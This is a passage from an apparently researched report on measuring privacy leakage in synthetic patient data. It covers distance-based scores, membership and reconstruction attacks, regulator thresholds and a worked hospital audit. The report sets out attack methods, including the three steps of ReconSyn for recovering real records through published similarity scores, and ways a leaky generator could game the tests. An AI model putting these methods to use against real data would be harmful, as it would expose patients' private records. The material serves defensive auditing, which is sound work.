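| Nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) | That distance divided by the distance to the second-nearest training record | The 5th percentile is no lower than for held-out records |

The 5th percentile is the value that separates the lowest 5 per cent of rows from the rest. A low NNDR means a row is much closer to one real person than to any other, so this score should give extra warning about outliers.

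The pass marks depend on held-out records because a distance means little by itself. In a table with few columns, even unrelated people have similar rows. The held-out patients' distances show how close two groups from the same population naturally are.

Producers use different rules to calculate a "DCR", so the figures for two products may not measure the same thing. Some report the average distance without comparing it with held-out records. *ReMIA* (2026) calculates the share of training records that lie closer to the synthetic data than to the held-out data, and a share well above 50 per cent indicates a leak.

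### What the scores catch

The best evidence for similarity scores is *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, by Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025). Both lead researchers work for Aindo, a synthetic data vendor. The team deliberately created leaks in three datasets and checked whether the scores changed.

The first test mixed real training records into a harmless table. DCR, scaled so that 0 means no detectable risk and 1 means that every row is a copy, rose roughly in line with the share of copied records. The second test used RealTabFormer, a language-model generator that had been made to overfit badly. DCR rose from almost 0 to between 0.48 and 0.57, and the risk measured by Anonymeter's singling-out attack rose to between 0.67 and 0.79.

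The identical match share was less dependable. On Texas hospital records, it reached only 1.6 per cent for the overfitted generator, although the singling-out attack measured a risk of 0.67. The generator had produced many close copies but few exact ones.

DCR took between 7 seconds and just over two minutes to compute, while one of the attribute inference attacks took up to 27 minutes. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues conclude that speed and stability are reasons to prefer similarity scores, but they also recommend using several measures together.

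A failed DCR test is therefore a good reason to look for copying. The auditor should read any rows that match exactly, since some matches may be coincidences, as Massoli and Spagnuolo point out.

### How a table can pass while exposing a patient

Suppose the hospital generates 5,000 synthetic patients and computes all three scores, measuring distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Held-out patients | Synthetic patients | Result |
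|---|---|---|---|
| Rows identical to a training record | 40 | 31 | Pass |
| DCR, 5th percentile | 0.08 | 0.09 | Pass |
| NNDR, 5th percentile | 0.45 | 0.47 | Pass |

Thirty of the 31 matching rows describe common kinds of patient. The other copies the record of a 24-year-old man with Wilson disease, the only patient in either half of the data who has it. An employer who knows his age, sex, district and month of admission could learn his diagnosis from the row. Deleting it would reduce the number of matches from 31 to 30 and barely change the other two scores.

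A much worse generator could pass these tests. The 5th percentile of 5,000 distances is the 250th smallest, so the test result does not depend on how close the nearest 249 rows are. A generator could copy 249 patients' records, change each length of stay by a day to avoid exact matches, and pass all three tests if its other rows were far enough away.

Ganev describes an even simpler failure, in which a producer publishes the held-out records and calls them synthetic. The two sets of distances are then identical, so the table passes even though it contains half of the real data.

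The tests also reject harmless tables. Ganev drew 1,000 tables from the same artificial distribution as the "real" data without using the real records, so none of them could leak anything. Only 274 passed all three tests. All 1,000 passed on identical matches, 48 per cent passed on DCR and 38 per cent on NNDR. A DCR pass rate of about half is expected, because when two random samples come from one population, either is equally likely to lie closer to a third. A developer whose table failed could keep generating new ones until one passed, which at this rate would take fewer than four attempts on average.

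Du and Li object that DCR averages over people and treats closeness as influence. If real patients fall into two tight clusters, any faithful synthetic row will lie close to some patient, whether or not that patient's record was in the training data. They propose training about 80 generators on random halves of the data and measuring, for each record, how much its nearest synthetic neighbour changes when the record is included. The table's score is the largest change for any record. This comes closer to the EDPB's comparison with and without one person's data, but it lacks the speed that makes DCR attractive. It can also miss the leak when a program adds the same large number to every value, even though anyone who knew the number could recover the whole table.

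### Attacks on tables that pass

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) ran membership attacks on more than 10,000 synthetic tables and checked which of them counted as private under the similarity scores. They generated the tables with BayNet, CTGAN and IndHist, which copies each column separately. The real data came from the US census, the UK census and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. For each of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, they attacked the 100 most isolated records, using 1,000 shadow models.

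In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed all three tests. In the other two, 12 per cent of BayNet's tables failed on the UK census and 0.4 per cent failed on the bank data. Yet in most combinations the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 on a significant fraction of the 100 records, and of at least 0.8 on some. When the researchers left out the UK census tables that had failed, the attack worked just as well on the rest, so the tests had not separated riskier tables from safer ones.

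These records were the most likely to be exposed, but the failure was not limited to them. The researchers attacked all 1,000 training records in only one set-up, and found 200 with an AUC of at least 0.6 even though every table had passed.

They then tested two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, on transactions from a Czech bank. All 20 tables passed the DCR test. The attack, using only the synthetic data, found more than 5 per cent of members without a false positive on most tables, and more than 10 per cent on some. Each test had 200 members and 200 non-members, so an attack that assigned scores at random would find about 0.5 per cent. An attacker with access to the model's parameters found more than 20 per cent on every TabDDPM table.

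Average distance was no better as a guide to which tables leaked more. If it worked, tables with larger distances would leak less, so distance would have a clearly negative correlation with attack success. Yao and colleagues measured four correlations, which ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. These are imprecise because each is based on ten tables, but none supports using DCR to rank tables by risk.

The most exposed record in the experiments with the older generators shows how a distance score can miss a leak. Only one person in the US census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92 per cent of CTGAN's synthetic tables when that person's record was in the training data, and never when it was left out. An attacker who looked for the value would judge membership correctly 96 per cent of the time. DCR missed this because a single column out of 15 has little effect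 on the distance, and the synthetic rows containing the value were not the closest to the person's real record.

Checking for unique values would catch this leak, and taking the list of countries from an outside source would prevent it. Yao and colleagues reply that such a check covers only one kind of leak, and that others depend on combinations of columns nobody has thought to check.

The Aindo study's results are compatible with these. The study created leaks that pulled many synthetic rows towards real ones, then compared the scores mostly with attacks that also rely on closeness or uniqueness. It left out shadow-model attacks, which it describes as unrealistic in many cases. Together, the two studies suggest that DCR can detect a generator that copies widely but will often miss one that exposes a few people.

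### How published scores expose records

Attackers can use similarity scores to recover whole records as well as to confirm a guess. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, designed an attack called ReconSyn that recovers outliers from the training data. The attacker has no real records and doesn't know what type of generator produced the data, but can draw synthetic tables, edit them and submit them for scoring. The attack has three steps:

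1. Draw a large synthetic table and find its smallest, most isolated clusters, where outliers are likely to be.
2. Draw many more tables, pick out the rows in those regions, and find each row's distance from the nearest training record. A distance of zero means the attacker has recovered a real record.
3. Take the near misses and change one column at a time, keeping any change that reduces the distance.

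The scoring tool reports figures for a whole table, so the attacker has to work out the distance for a single row. Suppose distance is the number of columns in which a row differs from its nearest training record, and a common synthetic row has a distance of 1. The attacker submits 100 copies of the common row with one suspect row, and the tool reports an average distance of 1.0198. The total for the 101 rows is therefore 103, and the suspect row's distance is 3. The copies also help the table pass the tests.

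Changing one column at a time takes far fewer guesses than trying every possible row. If the hospital's six columns had 90, 2, 10, 12, 60 and 200 possible values, there would be about 259 million possible rows. An attacker who started from a near miss and changed the columns one at a time would need at most 374 guesses to try every value in each.

The table shows the share of outliers recovered by the second step alone and after the third. Adult and Census contain census records, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. The MNIST figures also count images recovered with one wrong pixel.

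| Generator | Adult | Census | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 44% → 95% | 54% → 98% | 0% → 99% |
| MST | 5% → 90% | 84% → 99% | 0% → 97% |
| DPGAN | 2% → 78% | 15% → 82% | 0% → 97% |
| PATE-GAN | 2% → 81% | 37% → 83% | 0% → 97% |
| CTGAN | 0% → 80% | 74% → 90% | 0% → 80% |

On a smaller version of Adult, the second step was enough to recover 96 to 100 per cent. The attacker sampled up to 5,000 tables from a single trained generator, and each step took less than a day on one server.

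Most of this leakage comes from the scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 95 per cent of the outliers even when they attacked a source of artificial data that had never used the training records. ReconSyn is strong evidence against giving users a scoring tool, but we can infer little from it about the risk of publishing a table without one. With one table and one set of scores, the attack recovered 8 to 17 per cent of outliers in the small dataset, where most of its guesses were wrong, and nothing from the other datasets. The hospital's plan to publish one table and no scores would prevent this attack.

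Differential privacy in the generator does not prevent leakage through similarity scores that have no noise. Suppose someone submits a single row that matches patient 8 from the clinic. The identical match share is always 100 per cent if patient 8 is in the training data and always zero otherwise, so the score cannot satisfy differential privacy at any epsilon unless delta is 1. In experiments on the small dataset, ReconSyn recovered more than 95 per cent of outliers even from generators with an epsilon of 0.1.

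A vendor could add noise to each score, but every request would then use up some of the privacy budget. At an epsilon of 0.01 per request, 5,000 requests would give a total epsilon of 50 under the simplest accounting. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" would reveal less, though Ganev and De Cristofaro think an attacker could still find approximate matches. A limit on requests is hard to enforce when the software runs on the client's computers. In that setting, the danger comes from users allowed to generate data but not to see the real records.

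### What a panel of experts agreed

Pilgram and colleagues reviewed the existing privacy measures and turned their conclusions into 11 statements to see where specialists agreed. In 2024, 13 privacy researchers rated the statements anonymously over three rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers after each round. Consensus meant that the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point on a five-point scale. The panel agreed with 10 statements and was uncertain about one.

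One of the ten is that nobody should use a similarity score alone to report privacy, because closeness matters only if someone could identify the real person and learn something true about them. A synthetic row that closely resembles hundreds of patients reveals little about any of them. A row that matches one patient's age and district but has the wrong diagnosis does not reveal that patient's illness.

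The panel also agreed that epsilon is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero, and that data produced with differential privacy need the same tests as any other synthetic data. Jean Louis Raisaro, who defended larger epsilons in the SYNTHIA interview, was on the panel. The two positions are compatible, because an epsilon of 10 can limit attacks even though it doesn't measure how much a particular table discloses.

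The panel recommends measuring membership and attribute disclosure instead of similarity scores. For attribute disclosure, it supports comparing the attacker's accuracy with a non-member baseline, and would consider a gap unacceptable only if the accuracy is also high in absolute terms. For membership disclosure, it recommends comparing the attacker's result with guessing. The panel was uncertain about a proposed limit of 0.2 for this relative score, so specialists have no agreed pass mark.

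Other recommendations affect how an auditor sets up a test. The panel recommends testing every record, not only those that look vulnerable, and reporting results for several synthetic tables as well as the one under review. It also recommends basing attacks on the columns an attacker might plausibly know. In simulations on ten health datasets, matching on all 20 columns gave a lower estimate of risk than matching on fewer, because few synthetic rows match a patient on every column. Two of the 13 experts disagreed with this recommendation. The panel's comments included the objection that any column could be known to somebody.

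Pilgram and colleagues also give an example where an attack's precision depends on whom the attacker considers. They simulated training data on 1,000 people drawn from 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. Precision was much lower when the targets came from all 322,835 young people in the city instead of only those with HIV. The wider group is the relevant one for someone trying to discover a neighbour's diagnosis.

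The panel consisted of technical experts and considered only fully synthetic tables. Agreement among 13 people is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the attacks by Yao and colleagues support the panel's conclusion about similarity scores.

### What vendors claim

Ganev and De Cristofaro examined the public material of 12 vendors. Eleven claimed that their products complied with privacy regulations, and seven offered differential privacy. Nine used at least one of the three similarity scores, and the other three used filters that remove synthetic rows too close to real ones.

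Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung reviewed the documentation of seven commercial tools for their 2026 paper.

| Tool | Differential privacy | Evidence of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic.ai | Optional, off by default | None |
| Hazy (SAS) | Mentioned | The vendor's own risk scores |
| YData | Optional | Internal tests, including inference attacks |
| Gretel | Optional | Internal privacy scores |
| Syntho | None mentioned | Evaluation by SAS experts, mostly of data quality |
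| MOSTLY AI | Optional | Security certificates (SOC 2 and ISO 27001) |
| DataCebo | Adjustable epsilon | A bundled tool for measuring it |

None of these entries describes an independent test of what an attacker could infer. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates cover how a company protects the data it handles, but a company can store real records securely and still train a generator that memorises them.

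Vendors' products also change. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung list differential privacy as optional for MOSTLY AI in their main table, but list none in their appendix. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that the company added it in November 2024, which supports the main table. A buyer should check which version is on offer and whether differential privacy is switched on.

Before publishing ReconSyn, Ganev and De Cristofaro gave the two main companies that used similarity scores 90 days to respond. One stopped offering privacy filters alongside differentially private training. The other added support for differential privacy and changed its marketing, but kept its scores. Ganev worked for a competitor, Hazy, at the time, so the findings need confirmation from others. Yao and colleagues provide some confirmation, although Ganev was also part of that team.

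The Aindo study, which gives the vendors' side, argues that regulators ask about means an attacker is reasonably likely to use, and that few attackers can query a generator or have the resources to train shadow models. This is a fair objection to treating every successful shadow-model attack as proof that data are personal, but it does not justify calling a table anonymous because it passed a DCR test. An attacker can notice the only Dutch-born person in a census without using shadow models.

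### What researchers report

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung also searched for words related to synthetic data and privacy in about 18,000 papers accepted by three leading conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ACL) in 2024 and 2025. Among the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data, few combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack.

The search is too crude to give a reliable percentage. It counted words such as "confidential" as privacy claims, and NeurIPS papers nearly always contain privacy language because the conference requires ethics statements. It also counted "epsilon" and "Laplace" as signs of a formal guarantee, though both are common in papers unrelated to privacy. And in many of the papers, the data was generated to improve a model rather than to protect privacy.

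Reviews of medical research provide clearer evidence, because the data describe patients and privacy is often the stated purpose. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues summarise a review by Kaabachi and colleagues of 92 papers on synthetic medical data. Seventy-eight of them presented synthetic data as a way to protect privacy, but only 39 of the 92 assessed privacy. Fifteen of those 39 relied solely on differential privacy or data masking, so 24 measured the risk in the data.

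Privacy measurements can be weak. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* sets a target of zero or more for the minimum distance to closest record (DCR). Every distance is at least zero, so a table made entirely of copied patient records would meet the target. The study also reports membership attacks with an AUC of about 0.50, which is better evidence of privacy. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a review of synthetic records that follow patients over time, found that 69 per cent of studies generated only one synthetic dataset, so they could not show how much their results varied between releases.

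### Why the gap persists

Part of the explanation is that membership attacks can take a long time to run. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* gives the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week. Training shadow models before each release would delay the data and reduce their commercial value. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's tests, established membership attacks on a single outlier took between 1 and 124 hours.

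The 13 attacks in Synth-MIA took about three minutes per table, so running time doesn't explain why so many producers run no attacks. Some researchers already use both similarity scores and attacks. *CoRTeC* (2026), for example, reports DCR, four membership attacks and a positive control made from real training rows.

Incentives probably matter more. A vendor that looks harder for leaks spends more and may lose sales if it finds any. Its clients rarely have the data or skills to check a reassuring score. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung argue that the market favours methods that keep data realistic and require little verification. Differential privacy makes data less accurate and takes specialist knowledge to implement, which may be why Ganev and De Cristofaro found it more often at larger, better-funded companies.

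Producers of synthetic data face little outside pressure to provide stronger evidence of privacy. The three conferences' instructions to authors do not specify how to support a privacy claim about synthetic data. European regulators reject blanket claims of anonymity, but Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung note that these regulators rarely require attack tests or numerical limits on risk. They also cite a 2024 Utah law as an example of US legislation that treats synthetic data as non-personal when they contain no direct identifiers. A producer relying on such a law would have no legal reason to run a membership test.

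## Deciding on release and checking again afterwards

The hospital has to decide how much measured leakage is too much, and it should set its limits before it sees any test results, because people can usually find a reason to accept a number they already have. Published thresholds can serve as a starting point, but most were designed for other kinds of data or for measuring something else.

### Where numerical limits come from

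The best-known limit for health data is a 0.09 probability of re-identifying any individual. The European Medicines Agency recommends this maximum for trial participants in the clinical reports it publishes, which drug companies submit to it, and Health Canada uses the same figure. The probability is 1 divided by the number of participants who share the same identifying details, such as age, sex and country, so each person should be in a group of about 11. The European agency based the figure on a report by the US Institute of Medicine and on earlier public releases of health data. It lets companies justify a different limit and says a higher risk could be acceptable when security measures and contracts restrict who sees the data.

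The calculation assumes that each record belongs to a different real person. In a synthetic table, 20 rows could all copy one patient. The group size would be 20 and the apparent risk 0.05, which is within the limit, even though the rows expose that patient's record. The limit applies to the person at highest risk, so it doesn't mean that an attack may expose 9 per cent of patients.

For membership attacks, several researchers have used a limit of 0.2 on a relative F1 score. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of members that the attack finds. The relative score is

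F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive)

where F_naive is the score of someone who guesses without the synthetic data. Pilgram and colleagues proposed 0.2 to their panel because of these precedents. The panel's comments explain why it remained uncertain. Some objected to any default value, because people might rely on it without considering the context, and some saw too little evidence for this one.

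The 0.2 limit can also miss a leak that affects only a few people. The attack described earlier flags 20 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members. It misses 980 members, so its F1 is only 0.04, while flagging everyone would score 0.67. Its relative score is therefore −1.9, well below the limit, although 20 of the 21 people it flags are members. If the score used precision alone, the same attack would get 0.9, well above the limit. Pilgram and colleagues advise auditors to weight precision and recall according to what the attacker wants.

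Limits on epsilon vary just as widely. Pilgram and colleagues cite studies that describe values below 3 as low, a value of 4 as reasonable and anything below 10 as acceptable. Singapore's data protection commission notes that no numerical threshold is universally accepted, according to Privacy World's *Singapore Unveils Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024).

A data holder can still start from a published figure and adjust it. Pilgram and colleagues suggest a stricter limit when the data are sensitive or the potential harm is serious, and a looser one if the people in the data consented or if the release would greatly benefit them or society. They would require a table to pass every relevant measure, so a low membership risk cannot make up for a high attribute risk.

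### What a null result supports

Suppose an auditor attacks 300 randomly chosen members and succeeds against none of them. If a share q of all members were exposed, the chance of choosing no exposed members would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when q is 0.99 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with about 1 in 100 members being exposed, or 50 of the hospital's 5,000.

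A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of targets. To rule out exposure of more than 1 in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 targets. The hospital planned shadow models for only 50 random members. If the attack failed against all 50, as many as nearly 6 per cent of members, or about 290 patients, could still be exposed.

These figures assume that the attack detects every exposed person it targets. If a positive control shows that it detects only half of them, the limit from 300 targets doubles to 2 per cent. Testing all 5,000 members removes sampling uncertainty, but a weak attack would still miss exposed people.

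A null result also covers only the attacks that the auditor ran. In *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), the diffusion model TabSyn resisted the attacks tested, but others might succeed. Ward and colleagues warn that no membership attack is guaranteed to find the largest leak in a table. Massoli and Spagnuolo limit their near-chance result to the attacks and people they tested, and leave open what a better-informed attacker could do. The hospital's report should limit its findings in the same way and state the smallest leak that its tests could have detected.

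### The hospital's first table

Before testing, the hospital sets three limits. When one applicant in 100 is a member, no more than 10 per cent of the insurer's accusations may be correct. The leakage measured by the employer's attack may not exceed 10 percentage points, including the margin of error, in any group of patients defined in advance. No shadow-model attack on an individual patient may reach an AUC of 0.8.

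The first table fails all three tests. The insurer's attack flags 100 of the 5,000 members and five of the 5,000 non-members, so its precision is 17 per cent at the realistic starting odds. The employer guesses the diagnosis correctly for 70 per cent of the 250 members with rare combinations of age, sex and district, compared with 30 per cent of similar non-members. Shadow-model attacks exceed the AUC limit for 15 of the 50 most isolated patients and one of the 50 chosen at random. One row also copies the record of the only patient with Wilson disease.

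The hospital has four options: release openly, release under access controls, regenerate with stronger protection, or do not release. These results rule out open release. Access controls could keep the table from the insurer and the employer, and GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* advises that attacks are more concerning for public data than for data that stay within an organisation, but the hospital wants anyone to be able to download the table. Withholding it would make sense if the hospital could not fix the cause of the leak, or if fixing it made the data useless. Here, narrow categories make some patients stand out, and the hospital can change those categories, so it decides to regenerate with stronger protection.

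The new generator uses ten-year age bands, merges small districts and puts rare diagnoses into broader groups. It takes all its ranges and categories from public sources and trains with an epsilon of 1. The hospital also drops the filter that compared synthetic rows with real patients, because the privacy guarantee did not cover it.

### What stronger protection costs

Differential privacy damages information about small groups most. Suppose the new generator counts patients for each of the 15 pairs of columns and divides its epsilon of 1 equally among them. With Laplace noise, a standard choice, each count typically changes by about 21 patients. That is 4 per cent of a count of 500, but twice a count of ten. Merging districts makes the counts larger and the relative error smaller, but researchers can no longer compare the small districts. Other repairs, such as extracting column ranges with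 differential privacy, reduce the data's usefulness much less.

To compare several protections for text, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on 5,000 artificial patient records, plus copies of their 100 planted patients. Models trained directly on the records predicted unseen records best but leaked heavily. Models trained using DP-SGD with an epsilon of 8 leaked less, but they predicted less well than most of the others. Models trained on records in which a language model had replaced rare details predicted nearly as well as the directly trained models and leaked much less, even for patients planted 64 times.

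The test favoured rewriting, however, because the secret was a drug name that existed nowhere else and the instruction was to replace anything rare. A patient with common conditions in an unusual combination might get less protection. Rewriting also offers no formal guarantee, and Amin and colleagues could usually tell whose comments a model had rewritten.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 rate the rewritten records. Its privacy ratings closely followed the measured leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Its quality ratings had a correlation of −0.64 with the performance of the trained models, so the records it rated higher tended to produce worse models. The hospital therefore can't judge usefulness by how realistic the records look. It should run the analyses that researchers plan to do, such as comparing length of stay between diagnoses, on both the real and the synthetic data.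 Digital Health CRC's *De-identification techniques and privacy evaluation in synthetic data* asks data holders to document and justify any usefulness they give up.

### The second table

| Test | First table | Second table | 
|---|---|---|
| Insurer: members and non-members flagged, out of 5,000 each | 100 and 5 | 6 and 5 |
| Employer: correct guesses for the 250 members with rare combinations and for similar non-members | 70% and 30% | 40% and 40% |
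| Shadow models: patients with an AUC of 0.8 or more, out of 100 | 16 | 0 |

The second table meets all three limits. With 250 people in each group, the margin of error for the employer's attack is about nine percentage points, just under the limit of ten.

Differential privacy adds stronger evidence that the insurer can learn little about who is a member. If one applicant in 100 is a member, an epsilon of 1 means that no attack on this table, present or future, can make the insurer more than 2.7 per cent sure that a given applicant is a member. This assumes that delta is negligible and that the software, which the auditor has tested, is correct. The guarantee is weaker against the employer. A guess that would be right 40 per cent of the time if a patient's record were left out of the training data could, in principle, be right up to 78 per cent of the time if it were included. The hospital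 therefore has to rely on its tests and the broader categories to protect patients from the employer.

The planned comparisons between diagnoses still work, so the hospital releases the second table openly. This is a judgement, and a more cautious hospital with the same results might choose access controls, since nobody can recall a public file. The hospital also has to disclose that this was its second attempt, because a producer that keeps regenerating its data can pass the audit by luck.

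### A report that another auditor can repeat

The European Medicines Agency requires companies to follow a repeatable process and publishes their anonymisation reports with the clinical reports. Companies fill in a form that also serves Health Canada, as the European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) explain. A comparable report on synthetic data would need to contain:

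- a checksum that identifies the released file, with the generator's code version, settings and random seeds;
- the script that split the patients, the resulting lists, and the rules for duplicates and relatives;
- what each attacker knows, column by column;
- every attack the auditor ran, including those that failed, and how the auditor chose its settings and threshold;
- the counts behind each percentage, with margins of error, results for each group and results of the controls;
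- every step that used real records, with its epsilon;
- the limits set in advance, any rejected tables, what the audit did not cover, the reasons for the decision and who approved it.

The report must also state whether the hospital retrained the generator after the tests. Pilgram and colleagues assume that a data holder splits the records only to measure privacy, then trains the final generator on all of them. If the hospital did the same, a second auditor who repeated the tests would be checking a different generator from the one that produced the released data.

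Some of this material has to stay confidential. Anyone who knows the random seed may be able to reproduce the privacy noise and remove it, and exact similarity scores can help an attacker recover records. The hospital can publish rounded attack results and let the second auditor see the rest in a secure environment.

### More releases from the same patients

Privacy losses add up when the hospital retrains on the same people. If it publishes a new table every year for four years, each with an epsilon of 1, the total epsilon is 4 under simple addition. An attacker who wrongly accuses five non-members could find at most 14 of the 5,000 members using the first table alone, but up to 273 using all four. An audit of only the latest table would miss this added risk, so the auditor has to attack all the published tables together.

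Updates also let an attacker compare versions. Suppose the hospital adds each month's admissions, and the only new patient from one area in May has HIV. If synthetic HIV patients from that area first appear in the May version, someone who knows about the admission could infer the diagnosis. Less frequent updates reduce this risk because each covers more new patients. The hospital should also keep the same people out of training each time, or it will run out of valid non-members.

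If the hospital later lets customers query the generator, auditing a single table is no longer enough. The auditor has to test the generator itself, as Ganev and De Cristofaro argue, because extra synthetic records make attacks such as linear reconstruction more accurate. A valid differential privacy guarantee covers the extra output, but the auditor still has to check whether the query service reveals anything else, such as scores computed from real records.

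### Withdrawals, new attacks and leaks elsewhere

Deleting a patient's record from the hospital's database does not change a table the hospital has already published. To remove the patient's influence from future tables, the hospital has to retrain its model without that record. Retraining creates another risk, because anyone with both the old and new tables can compare them to see the effect of removing one person's data. In the clinic from the first section, synthetic patients with Wilson disease would disappear after patient 8 withdrew. The hospital can reduce this risk by combining several withdrawals with a routine update.

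A withdrawal can also expose someone else. Patients 5 and 6 share every value, so if patient 6 leaves, patient 5 becomes the only person in their sixties from South with diabetes. The auditor should therefore retest the patients who most resemble those who left.

New attacks can overturn an old audit result even if the data stay the same. *MIA-EPT* (2025), for instance, introduced a membership attack on diffusion models and found leakage in leading generators. The attack uses prediction errors and needs only the synthetic table. A hospital that has kept the list of people whose records were used for training, the held-out records and the released file can try such an attack without retraining the generator.

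Leaks elsewhere can give attackers information that the auditors did not expect them to have. If a thief published the hospital's admissions list without the diagnoses, the employer could have most of what a linear reconstruction attack requires.

### Models trained on the synthetic data

Recipients may train their own models on synthetic data, which gives attackers another target. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025), Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on generated text protects privacy. They had a large language model, Pythia-12b, continue 2,220 emails from the Enron collection, then fine-tuned smaller Pythia models on the output. To measure leakage, they gave each model a person's name and asked for that person's email address.

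| Model | Addresses recovered before fine-tuning | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 36 | 52 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 41 | 53 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 48 | 58 |

These are the highest counts across four ways of prompting the models. The Pythia models' original training data already included the Enron emails, and Akkus and colleagues conclude that the generated emails strengthened the models' memorization of the real ones.

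Some of the increase may come from better guessing. An answer counted as correct if it was similar enough to the real address, so a model that had learned a company's address format could succeed without remembering anyone. In some tests, Facebook's OPT model also recovered more addresses after fine-tuning, although its original training data contained no emails. OPT cannot have been recalling emails it had never seen, though the researchers take this result as confirmation of the risk. A non-member baseline, using people whose addresses appear in none of the training data, would help separate memory from guessing.

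In their second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-6.9b on legal questions and answers written by Llama 3, then tested whether four membership inference attacks could distinguish 100 court opinions in Pythia's original training data from 100 others. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.53 before fine-tuning, and between 0.73 and 0.87 afterwards in the worst settings. Chance typically moves an AUC by only about 0.04 with groups of this size, so luck cannot explain the increase. However, the researchers put the opinions into an instruction template only when testing the fine-tuned models, which may account for part of it. Higher learning rates also made the models more useful and leakier. Accuracy on legal multiple-choice questions rose from 7.8 per cent before fine-tuning to 22 per cent at the highest learning rate.

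The people at risk in these experiments are mainly those in the model's original training data, whom the producer of the synthetic data may never have considered. If the hospital generates its discharge summaries with differential privacy, the guarantee covers its patients in any model that others train on those summaries, but not people whose data the model learned earlier. Without such a guarantee, the patients are at risk too, since the second model in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment could sometimes complete planted texts it had encountered only through synthetic emails. A hospital that expects recipients to train language models on its summaries should train one itself and attack it before releasing them.

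### Events that should trigger a new audit

The European Medicines Agency tells companies to continuously follow developments in re-identification, and the EDPB recommends checking again from time to time. Reviews on a fixed schedule catch gradual changes, but some events require an immediate new audit.

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains the generator or changes its settings | Everything in the original audit |
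| It publishes another table about the same patients | All published tables together |
| It adds new patients | Differences between versions, especially for the new patients |
| It opens the generator to queries or publishes scores | Attacks that use many tables and every available score |
| It retrains after a patient withdraws | Differences between versions, and the patients most like the one who left |
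| Researchers publish a stronger attack on this type of generator | The new attack on the released file |
| Someone finds a fault in the software | The privacy guarantee and every release that relied on it |
| Related data leak, or another organisation publishes them | Linkage and attribute inference with the new information |
| A recipient plans to release a model trained on the data | Membership and extraction attacks on that model |
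| A new group of people gains access | The list of attackers and what each one knows |

If a new audit finds a serious leak, the hospital can block queries to the generator, stop distributing the file and ask registered recipients to delete it. It cannot retrieve copies that anonymous visitors have already downloaded.

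## What assessments and regulators should require

The hypothetical hospital voluntarily set its own limits, chose its own attacks and rejected its first table. A less careful producer could skip all of that, because most official rules let the data holder decide how to test. The EDPB's draft, for example, gives criteria for anonymity but requires no attack and sets no numerical pass mark.

### What official rules ask for now

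Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) recommends tests much like the hospital's. Its *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024, version of 20 July 2026) advises producers to attack the synthetic data to measure the risks of singling out, linkage and inference, and to generate the data again if the risk is too high. It suggests keeping about 20 per cent of the real records out of training as a control group. None of this is compulsory, and the detailed steps cover only tables. For text and other complex data, the guide advises producers to consider hiring specialists or independent risk assessors.

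Three contributors to the guide describe how they measure risk. One, the government technology agency GovTech, uses distance to closest record as a quick first check but says not to rely on it alone, citing *The DCR Delusion*. It then runs Anonymeter's three attacks and the membership attack DOMIAS, and suggests aiming attacks at people with rare values.

Parts of the guide would allow a weak audit to pass. The PDPC allows producers to adjust their risk limits after generating the data, to meet business objectives. Another contributor, the research agency A*STAR, advises setting the limit first, because a producer who sets it afterwards has "considerable latitude in justifying one's product". The PDPC also accepts that a company may need its synthetic data vendor to carry out the risk assessment, so the vendor would be judging its own product.

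For software testing, the PDPC suggests that test data should follow the format, categories, and minimum and maximum values of the source data, but not its statistical patterns. But copying real minimums and maximums can expose the people whose records contain them, so the developer should take the limits from a codebook or use round numbers instead.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, announced five reference models in May 2024 to help private researchers and companies generate synthetic data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Synthetic Data Generation Reference Model for ML and AI Development* (2024). Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists synthetic data among the subjects of six PIPC guidelines on AI and privacy law.

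The UK ICO's motivated intruder test does not require a particular attack or success rate. Ganev argues that similarity scores cannot satisfy it because they involve no intruder.

Health regulators' numerical limits, such as the European Medicines Agency's 0.09, come from work on real records. ISO/IEC 27559, the international standard on de-identifying data, lists example limits above and below that figure. Some producers have applied 0.09 to synthetic data, but the PDPC warns that the calculation behind it is very different for synthetic data.

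US health privacy law (HIPAA) gives a hospital two ways to de-identify records, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining de-identification*. It can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Or a statistical expert can document that the risk of identification is very small. Neither route requires testing the data with an attack, and the first gives hospitals a reason not to, because a test could reveal a leak in their synthetic data and so rule that route out.

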